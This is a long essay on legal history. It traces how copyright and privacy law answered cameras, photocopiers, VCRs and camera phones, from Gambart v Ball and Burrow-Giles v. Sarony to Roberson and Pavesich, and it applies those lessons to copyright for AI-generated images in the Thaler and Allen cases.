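# What past legal responses to cameras, copiers and camcorders predict for regulating generative AI

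## Cheap images, the laws they changed, and how to judge a legal response

Since 1839 a series of machines has made images cheaper to take, copy, send or invent, and courts and legislatures have responded to most of them with new law. In the United States the hand camera of 1888 helped prompt two Boston lawyers, Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, to argue for a legal right to privacy. Photocopiers and home video recorders raised the question of how much copying the copyright owners of books and films had to tolerate, and in 1984 the Supreme Court let Sony keep selling its Betamax recorder even though some buyers used it to infringe copyright. Camcorders and camera phones led to laws on where people may film and on sharing sexual images without consent.

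Generative models, AI systems that produce new images, video, sound or text after training on many examples, are the latest machines in the series. Lawmakers and judges must now decide whether a company may train such a model on other people's pictures, who is responsible for a realistic fake of a living person, and whether anyone may sell software that turns photographs of clothed people into fake nudes. Much of the law they use came from earlier disputes over cameras and copiers. That history can help predict which AI rules will work, if we look at what each older rule did in practice and not only at how famous it became.

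### What each machine made cheap

Making and sharing an image can involve several steps. Someone must take the picture, someone may want to copy it, and showing it to strangers takes a printing press, a postage stamp or a network. A picture of something that never happened must also be invented. A law that deals with one of these steps may do nothing about the others, so it matters which step a machine made easier or cheaper.

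Photography began as a pastime for people with money. After François Arago presented Louis Daguerre's process in Paris on 19 August 1839, opticians sold complete kits to the public. According to the Musée suisse de l'appareil photographique's *The first photographers' equipment*, a kit cost an average worker 100 days' wages or more. Each daguerreotype was also a single image on a metal plate, with no negative for printing copies.

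Nearly fifty years later, George Eastman's company separated taking a picture from developing it. The Kodak of 1888 came with enough film for 100 small round images, according to the George Eastman Museum's *Kodak camera (barrel shutter)*. The owner then sent the whole camera back to Rochester, New York, where the factory developed the film, made prints and put in a new roll for $10, according to WXXI News' *Eastman Museum Acquires Rare Early Kodak Film*. The Brownie of 1900 was a cardboard box with a simple lens, which Kodak priced low to sell film. People bought 100,000 in the first year, according to the Franklin Institute's *Kodak Brownie Camera*.

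According to Smithsonian magazine's *How the Rise of the Camera Launched a Fight*, Kodak had sold 1.2 million cameras by 1905, and newspapers had meanwhile perfected halftone, which turns a photograph into dots that a press can print. Papers paid twice as much for photographs of famous people taken without their knowledge as for studio portraits. Complaints about the hand camera were therefore often complaints about the press, which had made it cheap to distribute photographs and profitable to take them secretly.

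Office copying had a slower start. The copiers of the 1950s needed treated paper, and the copies smelled, curled and faded. Xerox's 914 used ordinary paper. *The office copier turns 50!* (Mehta, 2010) dates its announcement to 16 September 1959 and gives its speed as seven copies a minute. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Making Copies*, the company's engineers had guessed that very heavy users might make 10,000 copies a month at peak periods, but the first customers made 2,000 to 3,000 a day. The same article puts the world total at about 20 million copies in 1955 and 9.5 billion in 1964. Smithsonian magazine's *How the Photocopier Changed the Way We Worked—and Played* gives 14 billion for 1966 but attributes the earlier 20 million to Americans alone, so the size of the increase is more reliable than either set of figures.

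Sony's Betamax let people copy television programmes, as the 914 had let them copy paper documents. Sony advertised it as a "time-shift machine" because people could record a programme and watch it later, according to Smithsonian magazine's *This Revolutionary but Largely Forgotten Video Recorder Debuted 50 Years Ago*. It reached American shops in 1975 inside a television console. The University of Michigan's *History of Video Technology* and the National Science and Media Museum's *The first Betamax home television recording technology* give slightly different prices for the console. CED Magic's hobbyist page *1976* records that a recorder without the television followed in February 1976 at about half the price.

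The camcorder put camera and recorder in one unit. Sony's Betamovie of 1983 was the first for consumers, according to *Sony Betamovie BMC-100P*, a page from ACMI, Australia's museum of screen culture. IEEE Spectrum's *The Consumer Electronics Hall of Fame* stresses the convenience of its cassettes, which, unlike film, needed no processing. Bypassing the laboratory also removed a check on unlawful pictures, since a laboratory that develops film can notice one and refuse to print it.

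Which phone first carried a camera depends on the definition. Kyocera's VP-210 of May 1999 could store 20 photographs, according to Digital Camera World's *26 years old! First ever camera phone had a 0.11MP sensor*. The Mobile Phone Museum's *J-Phone* favours Sharp's J-SH04 of November 2000, partly because a rival from Samsung could transfer its pictures only by cable. Photographs were already cheap to take, and the J-SH04 made them cheap to send as well. Its pictures were poor, at 110,000 pixels, but its owner could attach one to a message, a service that became a household name in Japan, according to SoftBank News' *On This Day* (2021). J-Phone, the network that sold it, ordered only 2,000 of the camera version, which sold out within two weeks.

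Public image generators arrived in 2022. In July, OpenAI began admitting a million people to DALL·E, which makes pictures from a written description (*DALL·E now available in beta*, 2022). In August, Stability AI released a rival, Stable Diffusion, which a research partner quoted in the company's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* called "100% open. 100% free." The programmer Simon Willison explained in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* (2022) that Stability AI, unlike OpenAI, had given away the model itself, so anyone with a powerful enough graphics card could run it at home.

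| Year | Machine | Early price | Cost that fell most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1839 | Daguerreotype | 300 to 400 francs for a kit (Musée suisse de l’appareil photographique) | Taking |
| 1888 | Kodak | $25 (George Eastman Museum) | Taking |
| 1900 | Brownie | $1 (Franklin Institute) | Taking |
| 1959 | Xerox 914 | Mostly leased to offices | Copying |
| 1975 | Betamax | $2,300 (University of Michigan) or $2,495 (National Science and Media Museum), with television; $1,295 without, in 1976 (CED Magic) | Copying |
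| 1983 | Camcorder | About $1,500 | Taking moving pictures |
| About 2000 | Camera phone | About $325 for the Kyocera of 1999 (Digital Camera World) | Spreading |
| 2022 | Public image generators | $15 for about 460 DALL·E images (OpenAI); Stable Diffusion free | Inventing |

Processing a Kodak picture cost ten cents. The National Park Service's *Kodak Brownie* equates a dollar in 1900 with $29 in 2017, which would make that nearly $3. A DALL·E image cost about three cents and needed no camera or sitter. People had faked photographs by hand since the nineteenth century, but each fake took skill and time. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) reported that by September 2022 users were making more than 2 million images a day. Four years later, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) put the output of the company's image models at more than 3 billion a week, roughly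 200 times the 2022 rate.

The two generators also differed greatly in what lawmakers could target. OpenAI ran DALL·E on its own computers, so it could refuse requests. At first it rejected attempts to depict public figures and uploads that contained realistic faces. Stability AI had no such control over downloaded copies of Stable Diffusion.

### The legal terms

A *tort* is a civil wrong for which the injured person can sue for damages, whereas a crime is prosecuted by the state. In 1904 Elizabeth Peck, a widow in Iowa, had her portrait taken, and the photographer sold the negatives to a whiskey company. According to Smithsonian magazine, the company's advertisements presented her as a nurse who had drunk its whiskey for years. She was not a nurse and did not drink. Libel, the tort of publishing a damaging falsehood, suits a complaint like hers because the advertisements made false claims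 about her. It offers much less to someone whose face appears on a package with no false words beside it, and at the time it was usually the only remedy available. The *privacy torts* developed to fill that gap. They let a person sue someone who intrudes on, exposes, misrepresents or uses them without consent.

Courts award damages after the harm is done. An *injunction* is a court order to do something or to stop doing it, and anyone who disobeys risks a fine or jail for contempt of court. When a picture is still circulating, an injunction can be more useful than damages. But American judges are wary of orders that silence speech before a full hearing, and an order against one publisher does not ordinarily bind a stranger who has his own copy.

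*Copyright* instead protects the author of an original work, who controls for a limited time who may copy, adapt, distribute or publicly show it. The author of a photograph is normally whoever took it, so the person in the picture usually has no copyright claim. A fake portrait may therefore wrong both the photographer whose work was used to make it and the person whose face it shows, each under a different body of law.

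US copyright law allows some copying without permission under the defence of *fair use*. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of the work was used, and the effect on the market for it. No formula sets how much each factor counts. Courts can therefore apply the defence to machines that Congress did not foresee, but the makers of those machines often cannot know whether the defence covers them until somebody sues.

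*Secondary liability* is legal responsibility for an infringement that someone else committed. Copyright owners like it because suing the company that sold the recorders is easier than suing a million people who use them. But if selling the machine were enough to make a company liable, it would be impossible to sell a photocopier. The two sides in each case therefore dispute what else the company must have done to be liable, such as encouraging the copying, or controlling it and taking a share of the profit.

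Two further rules limit what American lawmakers can do about images. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech, including photographs and films, from government restriction. A law suffers from *overbreadth* if it forbids a substantial amount of protected speech along with what it may forbid. Suppose a state banned every altered picture of a person published without that person's consent. The ban would cover both a swindler's fake endorsement and a satirist's photomontage of the governor. The swindler could then ask a court to strike down the whole law because it also forbids the satire, even though a narrower law could have punished the swindler.

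*Section 230*, a 1996 federal statute, shields online services from most liability for what their users post. Someone defamed by a post can sue the person who wrote it, but usually not the website. The exceptions include intellectual property and federal criminal law, so a copyright owner can sue a site in cases where a victim of defamation cannot. The statute also covers only content that someone else provides. A company that helps create unlawful content is not protected for its own part, so it matters whether a service only hosted a fake picture or its model made it.

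### Four tests for a legal response

The first test is whether the response reached the harm that prompted it. Shortly before advertisers used Peck's portrait, New York barred the use of a person's likeness in advertising or trade without written consent. Such a rule fits her case closely. It does not help someone whom a newspaper photographs in distress and puts on the front page, although such pictures were a large part of what people feared from the Kodak. A statute that fails this test has done little, even if it burdens no honest speaker and survives every appeal.

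The next question is whom the rule bound, and whether that person could be found and could pay or comply. The whiskey company had an office, a bank account and a brand to protect, while an amateur with a box camera had none of these and might be a stranger in a crowd. This can affect whether a response works more than how well it defines the wrong, which is why lawmakers keep turning to manufacturers, publishers and hosts.

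The third test is what lawful activity the response stopped, since every such choice stops some. A rule against a machine affects all its users, including people who record a lecture or copy their own tax return. When a publisher drops a truthful picture for fear of a lawsuit, no court judgment records the loss, so the number of successful prosecutions or suits is a poor measure of what a law suppressed.

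The last test is whether the response survived both in court and through the next change of technology. A constitutional statute can still become ineffective if legislators wrote it around a device or middleman that later disappeared. A rule that relied on film laboratories to spot unlawful pictures would have missed everything on a camcorder's cassette. The tests also conflict with one another. Narrow drafting helps a law survive in court and spares lawful speech, but it tends to leave some victims unprotected. A duty on the manufacturer is easy to enforce but may deprive everyone else of a useful machine.

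### Why the record supports only cautious prediction

Eight machines in nearly two centuries make a small sample, and the legal responses to them were not independent, because lawyers arguing about one machine borrowed from the arguments about the last. The sample is also skewed toward the famous judgments in textbooks, since settlements, unused statutes and complaints that no lawyer would take leave little record. A case can become famous for its odd facts or well-written opinion even if it did not change what people did.

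Markets changed alongside the law, so it is hard to separate their effects. Film studios spent millions warning Congress that the video recorder would ruin them, then earned billions from it in rental fees, according to Smithsonian magazine. The Supreme Court's ruling kept the recorder on sale but did not create the rental business. The recorder's spread can't simply be credited to the ruling either. About 1% of US households owned one in 1980 and nearly 60% did by 1988, according to IEEE Spectrum. The ruling came in the middle of that period, but manufacturers also cut their prices every year.

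Manners also changed as people worked out when it was rude to point a camera at someone, and much of that happened without a statute. If fewer people complained about snapshots in 1920 than in 1890, we can't tell from the complaints alone whether the law protected them better or they grew used to cameras.

A prediction about AI deserves more weight if several different machines led to the same legal result and we can explain why, for example because it is easy to serve a court order on a company with a known address. A prediction that rests on a single famous judgment deserves less weight. One that depends on treating a generative model as a kind of camera deserves even less, because a camera needs a subject in front of it and a generative model doesn't.

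## Photographs and copyright, 1839 to 1903

A camera can copy an existing picture or make a new one, and each use raised a different copyright question. Publishers of engravings wanted to stop photographers from copying their prints, so courts had to decide whether a photograph of a work is a copy of it. Photographers wanted to stop rivals from copying their pictures, so they had to show that a photograph has an author. Courts answered the first question quickly, but the question of authorship took longer to settle, and people who make pictures with generative models now face it too.

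### Photographs of engravings

In Victorian Britain a popular painting could earn a lot of money as a print. A publisher bought the right to reproduce it, paid an engraver to cut the design into a metal plate, and sold the prints. Publishers and dealers who had made such investments brought most of the lawsuits, according to *The Scope of Artistic Copyright in Nineteenth-Century England*. Photography threatened their business because anyone with a camera could buy one print and sell small, cheap copies of it.

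Ernest Gambart, a London dealer, sued a seller named Ball over photographs of two of his engravings, one after Rosa Bonheur's *The Horse Fair* and the other after Holman Hunt's *The Light of the World*. Copyright had covered engravings since 1735, and a statute of 1777 forbade anyone to copy them by engraving, etching or "in any other manner". In *Gambart v Ball* (1863) the judges rejected the defence's argument that Parliament could not have meant a process that nobody had yet invented. They held that the words covered any means of copying. They also held that the statute protected a print's commercial value as well as the engraver's reputation, so it did not matter that a photograph was smaller or less fine. A federal court in New York reached the same result in *Rossiter v. Hall* in 1866. Neither country needed a new law, because the existing ones forbade copying in general terms.

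Before 1862, British copyright protected an engraving of a painting, but not the painting itself or a photograph. The *Fine Arts Copyright Act 1862* gave the author of an original painting, drawing or photograph copyright for life plus seven years. Cooper and Iljadica (2021) note in *Architectural Copyright, Painters and Public Space in Mid-Nineteenth-Century Britain* that it was the first British copyright statute to protect photographs expressly. Copyright in a commissioned picture normally went to the customer, unless the customer and the author had agreed otherwise in writing.

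The Act also made it quicker to seek penalties from an infringer, which helped against rival print sellers. But an injunction against a newspaper often came too late, because the paper had already sold the whole print run.

Parliament had protected "original" photographs without explaining what made one original. *Graves' Case* (1869) concerned a photograph of an engraving. Mr Justice Blackburn found it "difficult to say what can be meant by an original photograph", since every photograph copies some object, but he was willing to protect this one from further copying. Cooper's *Commentary on Graves' Case* (2018) calls his remarks brief and elusive, and they gave later judges little help in deciding what a photographer had to contribute.

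English judges came closer to settling who counts as a photograph's author in *Nottage v Jackson* (1883). The owners of a photographic company had sent an employee to photograph the Australian cricket team, then registered themselves as the authors. The Court of Appeal held that ordering and paying for the picture did not make them its authors. One judge looked instead for the person who had "superintended the arrangement" and put the sitters in position.

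### The portrait of Oscar Wilde

Congress extended American copyright to photographs and their negatives on 3 March 1865, on the same terms as prints and engravings. The earlier law had not covered them, since a federal court held the next year in *Wood v. Abbott* that a photograph was not a "print" under the 1831 statute. But the Constitution allows Congress to protect only the "writings" of "authors", and Congress had not explained how a photograph met that description.

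In 1882, the New York portrait photographer Napoleon Sarony photographed Oscar Wilde. The Burrow-Giles Lithographic Company printed 85,000 lithographs of one of the portraits without permission, and Sarony sued and won $610. The company appealed to the Supreme Court, arguing that a photograph merely reproduces by machine what is in front of the lens, so it is not a writing and has no author.

In *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884), a unanimous Supreme Court held that Congress could protect a photograph by copyright so far as it represented its author's own intellectual conception. Justice Samuel Miller reasoned that the Constitution's word "writings" had to cover more than text, because the first Congress, which included several framers, had given copyright to maps and charts in 1790, and a later Congress had added engravings in 1802. He took the word to include any form in which an author gives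 visible expression to ideas, and defined an author as the person "to whom anything owes its origin".

The company could still argue that a camera only records and conceives nothing. Miller conceded that this might be true of the "ordinary" photograph and expressly left the point undecided. For this portrait, he relied on the trial court's findings that Sarony had posed Wilde, chosen and arranged the costume, draperies and accessories, set the light and shade, and evoked the expression on Wilde's face. These choices made the portrait Sarony's work, even though the camera had fixed the image on the plate.

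The findings overstated Sarony's own role. Jason Allen, whose suit over an AI picture is described below, has cited an article by the legal scholar Christine Haight Farley as evidence that Sarony relied on assistants to stage his scenes and work the camera. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed in the same suit, calls this irrelevant because the Supreme Court did not consider the assistants' part. That is a fair reading of the precedent, but the history weakens the case as a guide to how much a director must personally do.

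### Bleistein and the ordinary photograph

Kodak put its first camera on sale four years after the Wilde decision. Most of its customers did not arrange their pictures with a studio portraitist's care, so if copyright required that care, their snapshots might not have been protected.

The Court lowered the standard for copyright protection in *Bleistein v. Donaldson Lithographing Co.* (1903). A rival printer had copied three circus posters at a smaller size, and the lower courts had refused protection partly because the posters were advertisements. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes thought it dangerous for people "trained only to the law" to judge the worth of pictures. He wrote that even a very modest work contains something "which is one man's alone", and that this was enough for copyright. He also rejected the idea that a picture drawn from life belongs to everyone, since other people could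 draw the same performers without copying the poster.

*Bleistein* did not decide whether a snapshot has an author. Congress listed photographs in the Copyright Act of 1909 without separating artistic ones from ordinary ones, and in 1921 Judge Learned Hand read that statute as protecting photographs whatever their degree of personality. He wrote in *Jewelers' Circular v. Keystone* that no photograph could be so simple that its maker had no influence on it. His ruling came 37 years after Miller left the question open. The long delay probably did less damage than one might expect, since few amateurs tried to register their holiday pictures or had any reason to sue over them.

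The photograph rules worked well against unauthorised copying. They restricted print sellers and lithographers who had premises, stock and money, and left everyone free to use a camera. The rules have also lasted, and American judges still use Miller's test, though they apply it more to the parts of a photograph than to the whole. In *Meshwerks v. Toyota* (2008) Neil Gorsuch, then an appeals judge, described a photographer's copyright as covering decisions about pose, background, lighting and the like. In *Harney v. Sony Pictures* (2013) another court held that a photographer could not claim the church or the blue sky behind a father and daughter. Protecting photographs so broadly has therefore not given anyone ownership of the things photographed.

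### When the machine is named as the author

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tested the limits of the rule by applying to register a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, which he described as made autonomously by his "Creativity Machine". According to Sterne Kessler's *Cert Denied, But One Thing Is Cert-ain*, he listed the machine as the sole author and himself only as the owner. In Sarony's case, this would have been like naming the camera as the author instead of the photographer.

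The Copyright Office refused, and in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) the federal appeals court in Washington agreed. The judges relied mainly on the Copyright Act of 1976, several provisions of which make little sense if the author is a machine. Copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, a dead author's widow or children can exercise some of the rights, and applicants must give the author's nationality or domicile. Another court had used similar reasoning in *Naruto v. Slater* (2018) against a monkey that took photographs of itself.

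Thaler's lawyers, whose Artificial Inventor Project collects the filings, answered that no provision of the Act expressly requires a human creator and that companies have counted as authors for more than a century. This answer isn't strong, because even when a company is the legal author, its human employees created the work. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026, without comment (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). The refusal left the appeals court's ruling in place but created no national precedent.

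Since 1988, Britain's copyright statute has covered computer-generated works that have no human author in the usual sense, and it treats the person who made the necessary arrangements as the author. This gives someone a right to enforce without treating the machine as a person. But it also comes close to rewarding people for ordering a picture, which is what the owners in *Nottage v Jackson* had done.

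### Are prompts like poses?

Thaler's case left open what happens when a person claims to have directed the machine. Jason Allen made *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* with Midjourney, an image generator, and won a prize at a state art competition in 2022. He entered text prompts at least 624 times, chose a result he liked, retouched it in Photoshop and enlarged it. The Copyright Office offered to register his own changes if he disclaimed the part Midjourney had generated. Allen wanted to register the whole picture and sued in federal court in Colorado in September 2024.

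Allen's argument follows *Burrow-Giles* closely. According to IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025), he says that Sarony became an author through his creative decisions, even though he used a machine and human helpers. Allen's prompts dealt with subject, tone, colours, composition and period style, which sound much like the decisions Miller listed. In his motion, quoted in Munck Wilson's *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler*, he claims "a very high degree of direct creative involvement". He also argues that some randomness in Midjourney should not matter, because a photographer can own a lucky shot.

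In a brief to the Supreme Court in Thaler's case, Bishop (2026) argues that a person who writes prompts needs to show only the minimal creativity that the law requires of other authors. She thinks the Copyright Office should register doubtful works and leave new questions of law to judges. A group of professors told the same Court that the Office's guidelines are unworkable and discourage innovation, according to IPWatchdog's *Professors Press SCOTUS to Affirm Copyright Protection for AI-Created Works* (2025).

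The Office replies that these arguments confuse how creative a picture is with who created it. It objects that Allen supplied ideas, which copyright does not cover, while Midjourney supplied the expression. It never found that the picture itself was not creative enough to protect. It compares Allen to a collector who commissions a painting, gives the artist general directions and rejects several attempts before accepting one. The painter is the author of that painting, even though the collector may have worked hard and have excellent taste.

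The evidence about Midjourney supports this. The prompt "celadon owl pitcher" produced twelve green owl-shaped pitchers that differed in shape, shade and eye colour. When another prompt asked for a happy white bunny with low ears, several results had high ears. Midjourney's own instructions warned that a request for a party with "no cake" would probably produce a cake. Sarony could see where Wilde's hand was before the exposure and move it. Allen could only accept each image or reject it and try again, and the Office found no sign that his first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney handled the last one. On these facts, his many attempts suggest persistence more than control over the image.

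The role of chance is harder to settle. Allen cites *Alfred Bell v. Catalda* (1951), in which a judge suggested that an engraver startled by thunder could adopt the accidental result as his own. The Office answers that the engraver still made the mark by hand, whereas Midjourney generates nearly the whole image from random visual noise and a trained model. But a street photographer also depends on events he didn't plan, and he need not disclaim the passers-by when he registers the picture. The better distinction is that a court can usually see what the photographer found in front of him and what he contributed by framing it, but it can't see which details of a finished AI image the user chose. Allen made this harder by withholding his prompts, saying that disclosing them would be like explaining a magic trick.

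The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (January 2025) adopted the same general position after an inquiry that drew more than 10,000 comments. It concluded that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone do not give the user enough control to be the author of the output. People can still own what they add or arrange. The artist Kristina Kashtanova, for instance, kept copyright in the text of the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* and in the arrangement of its Midjourney images, but not in the images themselves. The Office had registered hundreds of works containing AI material by the time of the report, and by January 2026 it reported thousands of registrations for works created using AI.

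A Beijing court accepted something closer to Allen's argument in November 2023. A man had used Stable Diffusion to make a portrait of a young woman, and a blogger published it without permission. The court held that the man was the author because he had chosen and adjusted the prompts and settings. *Copyright of photography and artificial intelligence* (2025), a journal article that compares the Chinese litigation and the American cases with the old debate over photography, recommends gradual change based on human agency. Both countries require a human to do the creating, but they differ over how closely that person must determine the details.

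The American rule is hard to enforce in practice. The Copyright Office examines about half a million applications a year and relies largely on what applicants tell it. It learned that Allen had used Midjourney because his prize made the news. A less famous applicant might not disclose it, although a court can later invalidate a registration if the owner knowingly gave false information. The rule has had no visible effect on the number of AI images, which grew enormously while the Office was refusing to register them as authored works. A general shortage of AI pictures is therefore an unlikely reason to extend copyright, though this growth doesn't answer the professors' concern about investment in expensive, carefully made pieces.

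Whether a company may copy other people's works to train its model is a separate question of fair use and licensing. Allen's case is also unlikely to settle the authorship question for today's tools. It was still pending on 28 May 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office’s Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026). The Office says that the most he can win is an order to reconsider his application, and that the judge must decide on the record as it stood when the Office refused him. The Office expressly leaves aside models released since early 2025 that let a user revise an image in plain English. Someone who tells such a model to turn a sitter's head, change her dress and move the lamp, while keeping the rest of the picture, makes choices much closer to Sarony's.

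## The hand camera and the right to privacy, 1888 to 1960

Copyright determined who could sell a photograph, but it seldom helped the person in the picture. This mattered less while portraits were made in studios. Early exposures were so long that anyone who moved came out blurred, so the photographer needed a sitter who knew about the camera and kept still. The sitter usually paid and had a contract with the photographer, in which a court could find an implied promise not to sell the portrait to anyone else.

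In the English case *Pollard v. Photographic Co.* (1888), a photographer had taken a woman's portrait in the ordinary way, then put it on a Christmas card and displayed it in his shop. Mr Justice North ordered him to stop showing and selling it, because he had broken an implied term of their contract and abused her confidence. During the argument, the judge asked about a picture taken "on the sly", and the woman's lawyer conceded that there would then be no contract or trust to enforce.

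By 1888 it was easy to photograph people secretly. Faster plates had cut exposures to a fraction of a second, and the Kodak, which went on sale that year, needed neither a studio nor a willing sitter. Contract law did not protect people photographed without an agreement. Even when there was one, it bound only the photographer, and not an advertiser who bought the picture from him. Some places banned hand cameras, while Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis looked for a remedy in existing case law.

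### Warren and Brandeis's argument

In *The Right to Privacy*, Warren and Brandeis (1890) argued that English judges had been protecting privacy for decades under other names. Their best example was *Prince Albert v. Strange* (1849). Queen Victoria and Prince Albert had made etchings for their own amusement. A workman who printed them kept extra copies, and a man named Strange got hold of these, planned an exhibition and printed a catalogue. The court stopped the exhibition and the catalogue. Copyright would have prevented Strange from copying the etchings but not from publishing a list of them. Warren and Brandeis inferred that the judges had really protected the couple's choice to keep part of their domestic life to themselves.

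"The Right to Privacy" (1890) gives the example of a husband whose diary mentions an evening when he and his wife ate apart. The courts would stop a stranger from publishing either the entry or the fact it records. The paper argues that ownership of the writing can't explain this protection, because the fact is not a literary creation.

Other cases rested on breach of confidence. In one from 1820, an employee had copied secret recipes for veterinary medicines. Warren and Brandeis thought a court would surely also stop a stranger who had obtained the recipes by trespassing. They concluded that the right held against everyone, including people who had made no promise, and that its basis was "an inviolate personality".

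The last step of the argument, which I find the weakest, was to extend this right from letters and etchings to faces. The courts protected a worthless letter as fully as a fine poem, and feelings expressed in music or drama as well as in writing. It seemed to follow that they should also protect a person's appearance and facial expressions.

Warren and Brandeis said little about the difference between a diary, which stays secret until someone opens it, and a face, which anyone on the street can see. American judges later relied on that difference when they rejected claims over pictures taken in public.

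The proposed right was also narrower than its reputation suggests. It covered publication, so a photographer could take a picture and keep it. It exempted matters of public interest, statements in courts and legislatures, most spoken gossip, and anything the person had already published or agreed to publish. A newspaper could report that a candidate for Congress couldn't spell, but could not report the same about a shy private citizen. Truth and good intentions would be no defence, because the wrong was the exposure itself. Victims could sue for hurt feelings and, in a few cases, obtain an injunction. Warren and Brandeis admitted that no fixed formula could separate private matters from public ones, and in practice the law would reach only flagrant breaches.

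Accounts differ on how far the camera prompted Warren and Brandeis to write "The Right to Privacy." Goodyear's *Dignity and Deepfakes* treats the portable camera and the mass press as a joint threat, much like deepfakes and the internet today. An older story blames Boston newspapers for their coverage of the Warren family's social life, culminating in the wedding of Warren's daughter. The wedding detail must be wrong, because Warren himself married in 1883, only seven years before the article appeared. But the article spends far more words on gossip columns than on cameras. It calls unwanted portraits the "simplest case" and press discussion of private affairs the more important one. Warren and Brandeis were probably angered mostly by the press and used the camera to argue that contract law no longer gave enough protection.

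They also had a recent example in the actress Marion Manola, who complained in June 1890 that someone in a box at New York's Broadway Theatre had photographed her by flashlight, in costume and without her consent. She won a permanent injunction after the defendant failed to appear, according to the Supreme Court of Georgia's review of the early American cases in *Pavesich v. New England Life Insurance Co.* (1905). Her victory settled little because nobody had argued the other side.

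### Roberson and the flour advertisement

The first decisive cases came from advertising. According to Barbas's *From Privacy to Publicity*, respectable people thought it degrading to appear in an advertisement, so few would pose for one. Advertisers instead obtained portraits from photography studios without asking the sitters. Congress had considered a remedy in March 1888, after businesses used the face of the First Lady, Frances Cleveland, to sell products such as cosmetics and ashtrays. History News Network's *Privacy Was Doomed by Imagining it as Property* describes the resulting "Bill to Protect Ladies", which covered only the wives and female relatives of American citizens and did not pass.

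Abigail Roberson was a teenager when she found her portrait on advertisements for Franklin Mills flour, under the words "Flour of the Family". *Roberson v. Rochester Folding Box Co.* (1902) records her complaint that the companies had printed about 25,000 copies, which hung in shops, warehouses and saloons. She said that people who recognised her jeered, and that she took to her bed with nervous shock and called a doctor. She sought $15,000 and an injunction. The companies answered that even if all this was true, the law gave her no claim. She won in two lower courts, but the New York Court of Appeals ruled against her by four votes to three.

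Libel law did not help Roberson, because the portrait was a good one and the advertisement made no damaging claim about her. Chief Judge Alton Parker suggested that other women would have taken it as a compliment. He found no earlier decision that recognised a right of privacy, and he feared that if he kept her face off a flour advertisement, judges would have to keep other faces out of newspapers. The same principle would then cover written descriptions, remarks about someone's looks and even spoken insults, which would produce litigation "bordering upon the absurd". A legislature could draw an arbitrary line at advertising, he wrote, but a court had to decide on a principle that would also govern later cases.

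The point about legislatures has held up better than the prediction of a flood of lawsuits. When the law professor William Prosser surveyed the field in 1960, about half the states recognised a right of privacy, yet he found only a little over 300 reported cases. That figure leaves out settlements and unreported suits, but it is small for seventy years. One reason is that judges excluded most claims against newspapers, the kind Parker had worried about.

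Judge John Clinton Gray, writing for the three dissenters, compared Roberson's face to an unpublished letter. He argued that if the law would stop a stranger from printing her private writings, it should also stop a company from using her face for profit, and that any commercial value in her face belonged to her. He thought she needed an injunction because damages could not fully repair the injury. But he also conceded that instantaneous photography was an aggression that society could not prevent. He objected to the commercial use, and would have left an amateur free to photograph her in the street.

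### A narrow statute and a general right

The decision was unpopular. The *American Law Review* wrote that it "shocks and wounds the ordinary sense of justice", and one of the majority judges, Denis O'Brien, took the unusual step of defending it in a law journal. In 1903 the New York legislature adopted almost exactly the rule Parker had suggested. The statute made it a misdemeanour to use a living person's name, portrait or picture for advertising or trade without written consent, and let the person sue for damages and an injunction.

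Two years later Georgia's judges reached a similar result without a statute. Paolo Pavesich, an Atlanta artist, found his photograph in a newspaper advertisement for life insurance, beside a picture of a sickly, badly dressed man. The caption quoted Pavesich as saying that he had bought a policy and that his family was protected, but he had never held a policy with the company. Its agent had obtained the negative from a photographer, who knew what it was for. Pavesich might have sued the photographer for breach of confidence, as Mrs Pollard had, but he also wanted to hold the insurer responsible.

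The Supreme Court of Georgia unanimously let his claims for libel and invasion of privacy proceed. Justice Andrew Cobb agreed with Parker that no court had expressly recognised a right to privacy before 1890, but he denied that this was decisive. He derived the right from natural law and from older rules against eavesdropping, unreasonable searches and nuisance. He noted that Roman law had punished people for drawing a crowd around someone by shouting. He answered the worry about difficult borderline cases by saying that judges and juries already handled them in other areas of law.

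Cobb's language was much broader than his ruling. He held that using someone's picture only to advertise a business expressed no opinion, so freedom of the press did not protect it. He did not decide whether a newspaper could print a person's likeness with an article about a subject connected with that person. He also said that privacy must give way where the public had a legitimate interest. Georgia therefore had a general right to privacy in principle, but its first case dealt with much the same conduct as New York's statute.

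New York's courts applied the ban on advertising and trade uses firmly, and not only to photographs. In *Binns v. Vitagraph* (1913), a film company had dramatised a shipwreck in partly invented scenes, with an actor playing Jack Binns, the ship's real wireless operator. The court held that a "picture" of Binns could include an actor's portrayal of him. That reasoning suits digital replicas, which also imitate a person without photographing them. According to the History News Network, Pauline Myers won under the statute in 1938 against a newspaper publisher that had altered her photograph to emphasise her semi-nudity.

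If selling newspapers made every picture in them a use for "trade", the statute would have covered nearly the whole press, so courts exempted pictures with a real connection to a subject of public interest. In *Howell v. New York Post* (1993), a photographer had trespassed on the grounds of a psychiatric hospital and photographed two patients with a telephoto lens. One was at the centre of a notorious criminal case, and the other, Pamela Howell, had kept her stay secret from almost everyone she knew. Howell sued the paper and lost, because the picture illustrated a story about the first woman's recovery and New York still had no general right of privacy.

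Georgia's right to privacy could cover injuries unrelated to advertising. In 1930 the state's highest court let parents sue over photographs of their malformed baby, taken after the child's death. The plaintiff in *Gouldman-Taber Pontiac, Inc. v. Zerbst* (1957) invoked the right over a letter to her employer about a disputed car repair bill. But in 1956 the same court rejected a mother's claim over newspaper photographs of her murdered daughter's body, because the crime was news. In *Cox Broadcasting v. Cohn* (1975), the US Supreme Court overturned a Georgia ruling for a father who sued after a television station named his murdered daughter, using public court records.

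The general right therefore gave more victims a remedy than the statute did, but it protected them much less than its wording suggested when they sued the press. Advertisers could tell what the statute required, and it survived a constitutional challenge in the US Supreme Court in 1911 and remains in force.

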